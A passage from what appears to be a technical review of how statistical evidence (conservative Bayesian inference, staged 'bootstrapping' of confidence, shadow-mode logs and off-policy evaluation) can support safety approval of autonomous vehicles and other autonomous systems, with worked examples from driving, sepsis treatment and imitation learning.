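No amount of safe driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the developers' goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates lower than that. The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question. An assessor who uses the pessimistic prior for the average failure rate to test whether the rate is below a limit will get an answer that is too optimistic.

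### Letting safe operation justify more of it

An authority deciding on the next stage needs to know how likely the system is to get through that stage without an accident, and may not need to know the failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) built a method around this narrower question and called it bootstrapping confidence. The developer starts with a small amount of operation. If nothing goes wrong, that record justifies a larger amount, which then supplies the record for the next increase.

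A clean record alone would give little confidence in future safety, so much of that confidence has to come from prior knowledge. If an assessor began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* safe trials the chance that the next *n* would also be safe is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is only slightly above one half when *n* is large.

Suppose instead that the assessor is 90% sure that the system is effectively accident-free, meaning that its design will cause no accident over any period that matters. Nothing is known about the other 10%. If the system is in fact faulty and fails with probability *p* per unit of operation, the chance that the next *m* units are safe, after *n* safe ones, is

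[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know *p*, so the conservative answer is the smallest value this expression can take. The expression is close to 1 when *p* is large, because a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, and when *p* is tiny, because a faulty system will almost certainly survive the next stage too. The minimum lies between these extremes. When *m* equals *n*, it occurs at the value of *p* that would have given a faulty system about a 49% chance of surviving so far. After 1,000 safe missions, for example, that value is a failure rate of about one in 1,400.

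At that point the expression equals 0.974, so after any amount of safe operation, the assessor can be at least 97.4% confident that the same amount again will be safe. This lower bound falls to 94.0% for five times as much further operation and 92.7% for ten times as much. It never drops below 90%, because a system that is effectively accident-free stays so however long it runs.

Bishop and colleagues also reversed the calculation to find how sure an assessor must be at the outset. The table gives their results for several lengths of future operation.

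| Next stage, as a multiple of safe operation so far | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no accident | Prior needed for a 95% chance | Prior needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Small stages need much less prior confidence than large ones. An assessor who gives a system a 50% chance of being accident-free can still justify 95% confidence that the next stage will be safe, provided that stage adds only a fifth to the operation so far. For very large stages, the prior confidence has to be almost as high as the confidence wanted, because the operating record adds almost nothing.

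The first stage begins with no operating record. If the prior probability that the system is fault-free is 0.9, the guaranteed probability of completing that stage without failure is 90% however short the stage is, because a faulty system could fail on its first outing. Keeping the stage small limits the harm from a failure but doesn't raise the guaranteed probability.

If the 90% belief is sound, the risk of at least one accident over a whole series of stages is at most 10%, however long the series, even when each stage has a worst-case risk of about 6%. The worst-case risks don't simply add up, because the failure rate that is worst for one stage is not the worst for the next.

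### How fast a fleet can grow

With a prior of 0.92 and a required 95% chance of no accident, each month of safe operation justifies five more. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation justified in this way the confidence horizon. For a fleet of constant size, two safe months justify the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. In a talk, Strigini applied the same factor to a growing fleet, where one safe vehicle-year justifies five more, and the resulting six safe vehicle-years justify another thirty.

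The horizon shortens when a fleet grows, because more vehicles share the same vehicle-months. In one of the 2022 examples, five vehicles built for a restricted site such as a mine run safely for 24 months. This record supports confidence in another 600 vehicle-months, which is ten years of operation for those five. But if a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Starting production at three a month and raising it to ten a month after a year keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months. The horizon recovers in either case as safe operation accumulates, so the benefit of the slower plan is that an authority has more time to notice trouble and react.

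For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues start with a weaker belief. The assessor is 80% confident that the car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance that the test period will be accident-free. The figures behind the table then allow the next stage to be three times as large as the total so far. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After that, the fleet has 13 accident-free car-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. The first month doesn't meet the plan's 90% standard because its guarantee is only 80%, so somebody has to accept that risk based on the work done beforehand.

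Over short distances, a car that has one accident in 100 million kilometres can be treated as almost accident-free. At 10,000 kilometres a month, it would have a 1% chance of an accident in a hundred car-months, well below the 10% that the plan allows. Over longer distances, this approximation becomes inaccurate. If the assessor never tightens the original bound, the calculation also still treats the car as no better than that bound, even after a billion safe trips. Bishop and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep adding evidence from simulation and verification while the fleet drives.

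The method depends on a prior belief that a system is effectively accident-free, and past failures give some reason for caution. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it. Expert teams had developed both at great expense. Bishop and colleagues think a high prior is plausible for a simple monitor on a mine truck, but they do not expect it for cars in general traffic, where hazards are harder to recognise and a car that stopped for every possible hazard would be useless.

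### What one failure does

A single accident invalidates the bootstrapping argument. If the assessor was 90% confident that the design could not cause accidents, that confidence falls to zero once the design causes one.

A serious accident early in a car's operation is strong evidence that the car does not meet its safety target. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, a car that meets it has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000. A later accident is harder to interpret. A car that meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million, while a car ten times more dangerous has a 37% chance of completing the first 10 million without one. Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot yet handle this middle period. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary statistics can measure the rate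 directly.

Under the classical formula, one failure raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or from 275 million miles to 435 million in the RAND example. Under conservative Bayesian inference, with the same 90% belief as before, one death raises the requirement far more, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The increase is so large because the assessor said only that the car was probably at least as good as the goal. The car might be so much better that a death would be nearly impossible, and in that case the death counts heavily against the belief that the goal was met. An assessor could reduce the requirement by stating more about how good the car is likely to be, but would need evidence to do so.

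Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames an accident on bad luck and asks to continue testing the same car. More often, a developer will look for the fault and change the software, so the earlier record will be for a version no longer in use.

### Carrying evidence to a new version or a new city

Strictly, the statistics apply only while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Summer driving is a poor sample of winter conditions, and one test car can't cover every region where a fleet will operate. Yet discarding the record of millions of safe miles after every update seems wasteful, particularly if the update was meant to make the car safer.

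Assessors usually apply earlier evidence to a new version, or to the car in a new city, through a "no worse than before" premise. They state a probability that the failure rate is no higher than it was. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles of its own a new version needs once the old one has driven the 69 million safe miles that gave 95% confidence in the human-level limit. The new version needs none if the assessor is certain it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure, which is more than the old version needed.

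That last figure follows from the assessor's claims, although it looks absurd. The assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version had met a very strict goal, but claimed no such belief about the new version. Confidence in the new version's safety therefore rests only on a comparison with the old one, and that comparison has a one in five chance of being wrong. An assessor with independent reasons to trust the new version should state them as well.

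Beyond a certain point, further safe operation of the old version lowers the guaranteed confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) attributes this to the worst case, in which the new version is worse than the old one exactly when the old one is extremely safe. In that case, each safe mile by the old version makes it more likely that the old version is extremely safe, and therefore more likely that the new version breaches the limit. In one of the paper's examples, the guaranteed confidence starts to fall after about 500 million safe trials.

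They avoid the problem with a stronger premise, which they call unconditional improvement. It holds that, however safe the old version really is, the new one is at least as safe with a stated probability. Engineers can sometimes justify this premise from the design. For example, if they add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, and the analysis is right, the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Historical averages aren't enough to justify the premise, because even if systems built by method B usually turn out safer than systems built by method A, a particular A system may have been exceptionally good and safer than its B replacement.

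If one in a hundred supposedly proven improvements does harm, the old version's record, however long, cannot raise confidence in the new version above 99% until the new version has some operating record of its own. Many updates are also not meant to improve safety, and one that makes a car quicker or smoother gives no reason to expect fewer accidents.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing a record in full or discarding it, and try to calculate how much old evidence should count. Their example is an unchanged car moving from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14% of the first period and 9% of the second, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car will be no less safe in the second. The required limit is one failure in 1,000 scenarios.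 Under these assumptions, 1,000 safe scenarios from the colder months replace about 120 from the warmer months. If the car already has 200 safe scenarios from the warmer months, adding the colder-month record raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where the benefit levels off.

An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is modest for a move to easier conditions. The example is hypothetical, and the rate depends on the beliefs chosen for it. A car's good record in summer would not give comparable confidence about winter, because the assessor would expect the car to do worse in winter.

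### Why falling disengagements don't fill the gap

Developers' records of disengagements, when control passes back to the human driver, also provide evidence that spans many versions. Disengagements are much more common than serious crashes, and their rate has tended to fall as the cars improve. Developers may be tempted to extrapolate this trend to the point at which the car is safe enough, as with the failure trends in the Department of Defense's guidebook.

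The curve can forecast disengagements well. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted software reliability models to 51 months of public data from Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project. They checked the forecasts against later events and corrected the models for past errors. They recommend using the corrected models to plan tests.

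They and their colleagues reject the disengagement count as proof of safety, for reasons set out in the 2020 paper. Whether a disengagement happens depends partly on the driver. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and drivers also miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the car improves, drivers come to trust it and pay less attention, so a falling count may partly reflect worse supervision. A company that has to publish its count also has a reason to lower it in ways that don't make the car safer.

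The objection most relevant to staged approval is that a downward trend in failures over fifty versions doesn't mean every version was better than the one before. The authority is approving the newest version, and if that version is much worse, the curve won't show it until failures occur. Extrapolating from the trend means assuming that the new version is no worse than before, which is the claim an assessor ought to defend.

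Disengagement records could still contribute to a prior, but engineers would have to remove needless takeovers and find dangers that nobody noticed. They would also have to show that forecasts they make with 99% confidence come true about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

### A riskier capability

A self-driving car in a new city still uses the same software to brake for the same kinds of pedestrian, so an assessor can compare weather records and traffic counts to judge whether the new streets are harder. Such comparisons cannot show how well a system will perform a new kind of task. Statistics on wind and terrain can help predict how a reconnaissance drone will fly in another region, but not how well it would choose targets if it were given that task. Evidence about shared parts, such as navigation, may carry over, but there is no evidence yet about a decision the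 system has never had to make.

The order of approval makes matters worse, because an authority that starts with the least risky capability expects the next to be more dangerous, which is close to the opposite of "no worse than before". If an assessor is 90% sure that the old version meets its goal but at most 10% sure that the new case is no worse, Zhao and colleagues' model gives a guaranteed confidence of zero in the new case before it has any record, however long the old record is. More trials of the new case don't raise that confidence unless the assessor also has a separate belief about the new case.

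The more harm a failure does, the lower the permitted failure rate must also be. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that sometimes overlooks a hazard. They class a resulting crash as serious if the car is travelling faster than 15 metres per second and as minor if it is slower, so the same perception failure does more harm at higher speed. If a new capability makes each failure ten times as harmful, then to keep the expected harm constant the authority must cut the permitted failure rate to a tenth and require ten times as many clean trials.

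So the new capability needs its own trials, and shadow mode can supply them without the danger. The formula at the start also applies to shadow decisions, provided adjudicators judge each one correctly. If the fighter that meets ten legitimate targets in five hundred reconnaissance flights makes the right shadow decision all ten times, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence only that it gets fewer than 26% of such decisions wrong. If it never chooses to attack on the other 490 flights, the assessor can claim with the same confidence that it would wrongly choose to attack on fewer than about 0.6% of similar flights.

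The word "similar" matters because an average can hide the conditions in which a system is weak. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose using shadow-mode records as Bayesian evidence, with a separate estimate for each combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. They tested this with an image detector on a public set of labelled driving pictures, not on real shadow-mode data. The detector found about 65% of the people in the pictures across all conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22, and their estimate for that condition was 25%.

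The full set had nearly 25,000 people, so the overall figure looked very precise and those 22 hardly affected it. They may also count as fewer than 22 independent trials, because people in the same picture share the same fog and light. Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers could exclude such a condition from the operating domain or collect more data in it. Collecting more data can be slow, because testers would need about 300 independent sightings in fog at dawn or dusk, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people in that condition.

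## What a decision that was never carried out can show

A count of correct shadow decisions is useful only if somebody can tell which decisions were correct. For each decision, a shadow-mode log contains the situation, the human's action and its outcome, and the system's proposed action. An authority that relies on the log has to infer what the outcome of the system's action would have been, and the inference can fail in four ways.

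Much of the research on this problem uses hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every few hours, doctors decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Researchers train an algorithm on old records and work out what it would have prescribed at each point. These studies face the same difficulty as silent trials, although the algorithm never runs on live patients. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that such records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received.

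### Disagreement is not error, and agreement is not correctness

The easiest way to score a shadow decision is to compare it with the human's, but the human can be wrong, and two different actions can both be reasonable. High agreement can also be uninformative. If a driver brakes in one of every thousand recorded moments, a system that never brakes will agree with the driver about whether to brake 99.9% of the time.

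Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm several times on the same sepsis records, changing only the random starting point of a step that sorts patients into groups. Each version chose from 25 combinations of doses, and the four later versions picked the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. Whatever the doctors prescribed, they must have disagreed with most of these versions much of the time. Those disagreements alone wouldn't show whether any version was better or worse than the doctors.

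Some researchers have tried to connect agreement with results by plotting the death rate against the gap between the dose a doctor gave and the dose the algorithm recommended. Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot and got a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where doctor and algorithm agreed. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, so the shape isn't strong evidence for the algorithm. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

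Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so a large gap between the two doses usually meant that the doctor had given a lot of the drug to a very sick patient. The curve therefore reflected how ill the patients were and provided almost no evidence about the algorithm.

Disagreements between the human and the system are still a good guide to which decisions adjudicators should examine. Adjudicators should also examine a sample of the agreements, since any mistakes the two share will be among them, though human reviewers have biases of their own.

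### The outcome that nobody observed

When the human and the system choose differently, nobody sees what would have happened under the system's choice. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that algorithms trained on the sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records had no examples of very sick patients who went untreated, so nothing in them contradicted the estimate that doing almost nothing would work better. A doctor can recognize this as bad advice only by using medical knowledge from outside the records.

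Other patients who received the treatment the system prefers may offer some evidence, but they may differ in ways nobody recorded. Suppose a surgeon clips an aneurysm only when the artery wall looks sturdy. If the wall's condition isn't recorded, clipping will look safer than it would be for a robot that clips every time. Statisticians call this confounding. Clinicians can argue that the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result, but Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check can confirm this.

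### Situations that the system would have created

Because shadow mode is open-loop, the human corrects the system's mistakes without meaning to. If the system would have drifted towards the kerb, the human's steering keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the system makes its next decision from there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. They studied systems that learn by imitating an expert, but their bound applies to any system whose disagreement with the expert somebody has measured. Suppose that a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that the system differs from the human with average probability *ε* per step in the situations that the human encounters. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

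*J*(system) ≤ *J*(human) + *T*²*ε*.

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that a single mistake can spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

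A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If it deviates from what the human would do at 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one deviation in that minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%. A shadow-mode log would contain an average of only 0.6 disagreements per minute. If the system were in control, the effect would depend on what happened after each deviation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the worst case, in which the system never recovers from a mistake. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils every step from then on. This car would spoil an average of about 149 steps out of 600. Over two minutes the average would be about 502 out of 1,200, more than three times as many for a drive twice as long.

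Most driving mistakes can be corrected, because a car that drifts a little can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action, followed by expert driving, never adds more than *u* to the total cost, the extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uTε*. If *u* is 5 and *ε* is 0.001, for example, the extra cost over 600 steps is at most 3. However, *ε* here is the system's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, and shadow mode cannot measure that rate because the system has to act to reach those situations.

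In the training method DAgger, the learner controls the task for part or all of the time. An expert says what the right action would have been in each situation that results, and those answers are added to the learner's training data. Supervised operation can give an authority the same kind of evidence about a finished system.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that an imitator's error need not grow with the square of the task's length if developers use a suitable training objective and apply the same policy at every step. The number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to the task's length or, where the total reward has a fixed range, not at all. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators did no worse on longer tasks. This result helps developers more than assessors, because an assessor who has only a disagreement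 rate from a log, and no assurance about how the system learned, can still rely only on the quadratic bound.

The result is harsher for systems that choose from a continuous range, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in control can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's own data, even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. They tested this on a deliberately hard example, where applying no control eventually did better than every imitator they trained. The proof covers imitators that respond smoothly and without much randomness. Planning several actions at a time reduced the problem in their experiments. In theory, expert data can also reduce it if they are spread widely enough to include many small departures from the ideal path. An assessor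 could check a log for that spread, since a log from a very consistent human driver would provide little evidence about recovery.

These are worst cases. A real system's error rate could be nearly the same in control as in shadow mode, so the size of the gap has to be measured by experiment.

### Dangers that are missing from the log

Some dangerous situations are missing from recorded drives because they are rare for any driver. An emergency that arises once in 10,000 drives has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 recorded drives. Others are missing because a careful human prevents them. If a driver always slows down near parked cars, the recordings will rarely show a child running out in front of a fast car, though a less careful system would eventually encounter this.

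A long failure-free log may therefore mean only that nothing difficult happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this using conservative Bayesian inference in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If an assessor has some doubt that successive trials are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because the worst case the assessor has not ruled out is a poor system in a long run of easy conditions, and that case explains the record better as the failure-free run gets longer.

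More recording of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, so testers have to look for the missing conditions or stage them in exercises. Staging them raises the difficulties with stand-ins that Porter and colleagues describe for the F-35.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of one decision-maker to estimate how well another would have done. The estimate is an average over many cases, not a prediction of what would have happened in any particular one.

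The basic method is importance sampling. Suppose that doctors give drug A to 80% of a certain kind of patient and drug B to 20%, while the system would always give B. An analyst can estimate the system's results by ignoring the patients who received A and counting each patient who received B five times. For a series of decisions, the estimated value of the system is

*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *wₙRₙ*,

where *N* is the number of logs, *Rₙ* is the outcome of log *n* and *wₙ* is its weight. The weight is a product over all the steps in the log:

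*w* = ∏ₜ *S*(*aₜ* | *xₜ*) / *H*(*aₜ* | *xₜ*).

Here *xₜ* is the situation at step *t* and *aₜ* is what the human did. *S* is the probability that the system would have done the same, and *H* is the probability that the human would. Logs count for more when the human acted as the system would have, and for less or nothing otherwise.

The estimate is unbiased under two conditions, which *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) calls ignorability and overlap. Ignorability means there is no hidden confounding, an assumption nobody can test. Overlap means that whenever the system might take an action, the human must have had some chance of taking it too. If doctors never give B to patients with kidney disease, no weighting of the data can show what B does to them. The paper adds that analysts can't detect this gap from the weights, because the cases that would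 reveal it are never logged. In shadow mode, analysts must also estimate the human's probabilities from behaviour, because nobody knows them.

Many autonomous systems are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation. *S* is then either 1 or 0, so a single mismatch reduces the weight of the whole log to zero. The table shows what share of logs would keep a nonzero weight if the human matched the system with the same probability at every step, independently of the other steps.

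| Match rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 55% |

At a match rate of 90% per step, only about one log in 194 matches at all 50 steps. From 10,000 logs, an analyst would have about 52 to use, and each would have to represent 194. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of logs needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This also holds for weighted importance sampling, a common variant that accepts some bias to get steadier estimates.

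The loss is severe in the sepsis records. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 of them had received exactly what the algorithm would have prescribed throughout. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167. The 25 were also atypical, having stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because doctors and the algorithm have fewer chances to disagree during a short stay.

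The same filtering made a policy of never treating anybody appear to beat all the others, including the doctors' own, when Gottesman and colleagues evaluated it with a form of weighted importance sampling. Only untreated patients matched the policy, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

A deterministic rule is easy enough to evaluate from logged decisions if people often do what it recommends. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), on choosing whom to treat with a limited budget, attributes unreliable evaluation to weak overlap. A lack of variation in the log itself is a much harder problem. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) identifies logs from a decision-maker that always picks the same action as a more difficult case than ordinary limited overlap. This matters for staged certification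 because the decision-maker in charge may be an earlier, approved version of the system. If both versions are deterministic, the log contains no outcomes for the new version's choices in situations where the two differ.

### Adding a model of the outcomes

Doubly robust estimators try to make up for sparse matches with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate is

*V* = (1/*N*) Σ [*q*(*xₙ*, system's action) + *wₙ*(*Rₙ* − *q*(*xₙ*, human's action))],

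where *q* is the predicted outcome. The estimate starts with the model's prediction for the system's action, then corrects it by how wrong the model was about what the human did. The name comes from the fact that, given overlap and no hidden confounding, the estimate is right in the long run if either the model or the human's probabilities are right.

With a deterministic system, *w* is zero whenever the human did something else, so the correction disappears. The estimate in those cases is just the model's prediction, and they are the cases an assessor most wants to check. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model was far too optimistic. Its predictions implied that the algorithm would save every patient and shorten their stays, and some of that optimism carried over into the doubly robust estimate.

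Weak overlap can distort the evaluation of even one-step decisions. *Should They Shoot?* (2026) evaluates footballers' decisions about whether to shoot, which they did on 31.4% of their chances. Both importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator overestimated the value of always shooting, because players seldom shoot from hopeless positions, so the data contain little evidence of how such shots turn out.

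*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that even a very large dataset can mislead. Rhee used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train algorithms to choose drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. The effective sample size was 0.21%, too small for importance sampling, so Rhee used fitted Q evaluation, which models the long-run results of each action. In one standard-looking analysis, the main algorithm scored better than the doctors (p = 0.0002). But the score depended heavily on patients' disability three months later, which reflects the initial severity of the stroke. After Rhee subtracted the result predicted by each patient's initial condition, three-quarters of the advantage disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test, not as a measure of the drugs' true effect. An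 authority could require such a test before accepting any estimate of this kind.

Developers can make evaluation easier by keeping the system close to human practice. In Pei and colleagues' design, a language model proposes treatments resembling those that doctors choose, and a separate model picks among them by predicted outcome. The language model gives an exact probability for each of the 25 dose combinations, which off-policy evaluation needs. On patients held back from training, the system's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to doctors doesn't guarantee that the records cover every treatment the system selects. This makes approval harder for systems that improve on people by acting differently, because evaluators are less able to confirm the improvement from human records the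 more the system departs from them.

### Judging one decision at a time

An authority also needs rules for adjudicating individual decisions, especially dangerous ones. Salako and Muhammad describe such rules for a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Assessors decide in advance what counts as a danger, without reference to the monitor's own score. Intervening is correct if continuing with the manoeuvre would have been dangerous by that definition, and otherwise allowing it is correct.

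If neither the monitor's decision nor any later intervention changed what happened next, assessors can tell from the following seconds of recorded sensor data whether the danger arose. They can also check the system's predictions by comparing where it expected other road users to go with where they went. If the monitor did intervene, the recording isn't enough, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors then have to use the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

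In shadow mode, a monitor can record "intervene" but cannot apply the brakes. If the driver carries on, evaluators can see whether the alarm was false, which they could not have seen if the monitor had braked. This evidence is missing when the driver also brakes, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had kept going. Those moments are likely to include the most dangerous ones in the log.

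Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that these simulations are more realistic than invented ones because they begin with the real behaviour of everyone involved up to the moment of disengagement. After that moment, the other drivers are simulated too, and Waymo says that models of human behaviour are still being refined.

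Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested reconstruction with world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given action. They used a driving simulator so that they could compare the generated video with the true outcome. They ran a scene in which, for example, another car emerges from a side street, then replayed it with the test car accelerating. The usual method gives a world model the new action and the video up to the decision. Two models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, on a scale where 0 means that the event is missing and 1 means that the generated video matches the true replay. The videos were convincing, but the other car was often absent or in the wrong place.

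Nothing in the models' input showed that a car was about to emerge. When Zhang and colleagues also used the actual camera recording from after the decision, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. An adjudicator should therefore keep the recording from after each decision, even when the human acted differently from the system. But the test covered only one second of driving, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Fixed scripts are reasonable for about a second, because human drivers need about that long to react. A reconstruction of the next half-minute would have to predict how the other drivers reacted.

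### What a coarse log hides

Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the software version, the synchronised inputs and the operating conditions for every decision so that it can be adjudicated later. Each decision counts as one trial, however many camera frames went into it. They also find that assessors need to know what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a coarse log might not distinguish the two.

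In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor is wrong in no more than about one in nine billion classifications. The monitor then completes some 900 billion classifications without a failure, which gives the assessor 95% confidence in an upper limit on its failure rate. Then it fails once, and confidence drops below 95%. Restoring it takes roughly ten billion further successes if the assessor ignores the type of failure, but about ten trillion if the assessor takes the type into account. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each making ten classifications a second, would reach the first number in about three hours and the second in almost four months.

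In another version, no amount of further success is enough, because the assessor can set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. The assessor then can't rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger and would err only by raising false alarms. If that is the case, one missed danger proves that this monitor isn't good.

Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor chose. The assessor with the coarse log leaves out the types of failure, which changes the model and can make the answer dangerously optimistic despite the conservative method. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest. With two failures of unknown type, the possible mixes are two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one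 of each.

The missing detail made no difference when the monitor had no failures. The reliability targets are illustrative, and the calculations assume that adjudicators label every decision correctly. A label based on a reconstruction could easily be wrong, and at failure rates this low, a few wrong labels would overwhelm the result.

### Which capabilities logs can judge

Logs are most useful for evaluating detection and diagnosis. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what the system recorded, and a biopsy or a later scan will often show whether the system was right. Evaluators don't have to reconstruct what would have happened if the system's decision had been carried out, and an error on one case doesn't make the next case more unusual. The evidence is still incomplete. Doctors order biopsies mostly for patients they suspect have a tumour, so a tumour that both the doctor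 and the system missed may count as an agreement until the patient falls ill. Rare diseases may not appear in the logs at all.

Single irreversible actions, such as placing a clip on an artery or firing a missile, are harder to judge. The system makes its choice in a real situation, before errors can accumulate. Adjudicators can often judge the choice itself, for instance by establishing later that the target was a civilian lorry, but they can't observe whether the missile would have hit it or whether the artery would have torn. Off-policy evaluation can estimate such results only if people sometimes take the same action in similar cases.

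Long interactions with people who react, or with adversaries, are the hardest to judge. Once the system first departs from what the human did, the log no longer describes the encounter the system would have had. A pedestrian might have waited instead of crossing, and an enemy pilot would have been responding to a different manoeuvre. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs to evaluate an AI health coach one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate for long conversations. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) adapts a doubly robust estimator to people who change their behaviour in response to a policy, but its guarantee depends on overlap, which shrinks with every step.

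An authority can sometimes divide a long task into parts that it can evaluate from logs. A robot neurosurgeon could record where it locates the edges of an aneurysm, and surgeons could compare this with what they find when they expose the aneurysm. It could also record which clip it would choose, and experts could review the choice. But each movement in an operation shifts the tissue, and sudden bleeding can force a change of plan. Evaluators can learn how the robot responds to the results of its own movements only by letting it operate under supervision.

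## Experiments comparing recorded decisions with behaviour in control

Researchers can measure how well recorded decisions predict behaviour by scoring the same system twice, once on recordings and once in control. Most experiments of this kind concern driving, because a bad driving system can crash in a simulator without hurting anyone. Researchers usually report the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 or −1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other.

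### The early evidence: 2018 and 2023

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recordings of an expert driver, then let it steer on 25 trips through an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the networks with the lowest recorded error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, so recorded error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared).

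Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed had made a large but brief mistake in a turn, which is hard to see in an average error.

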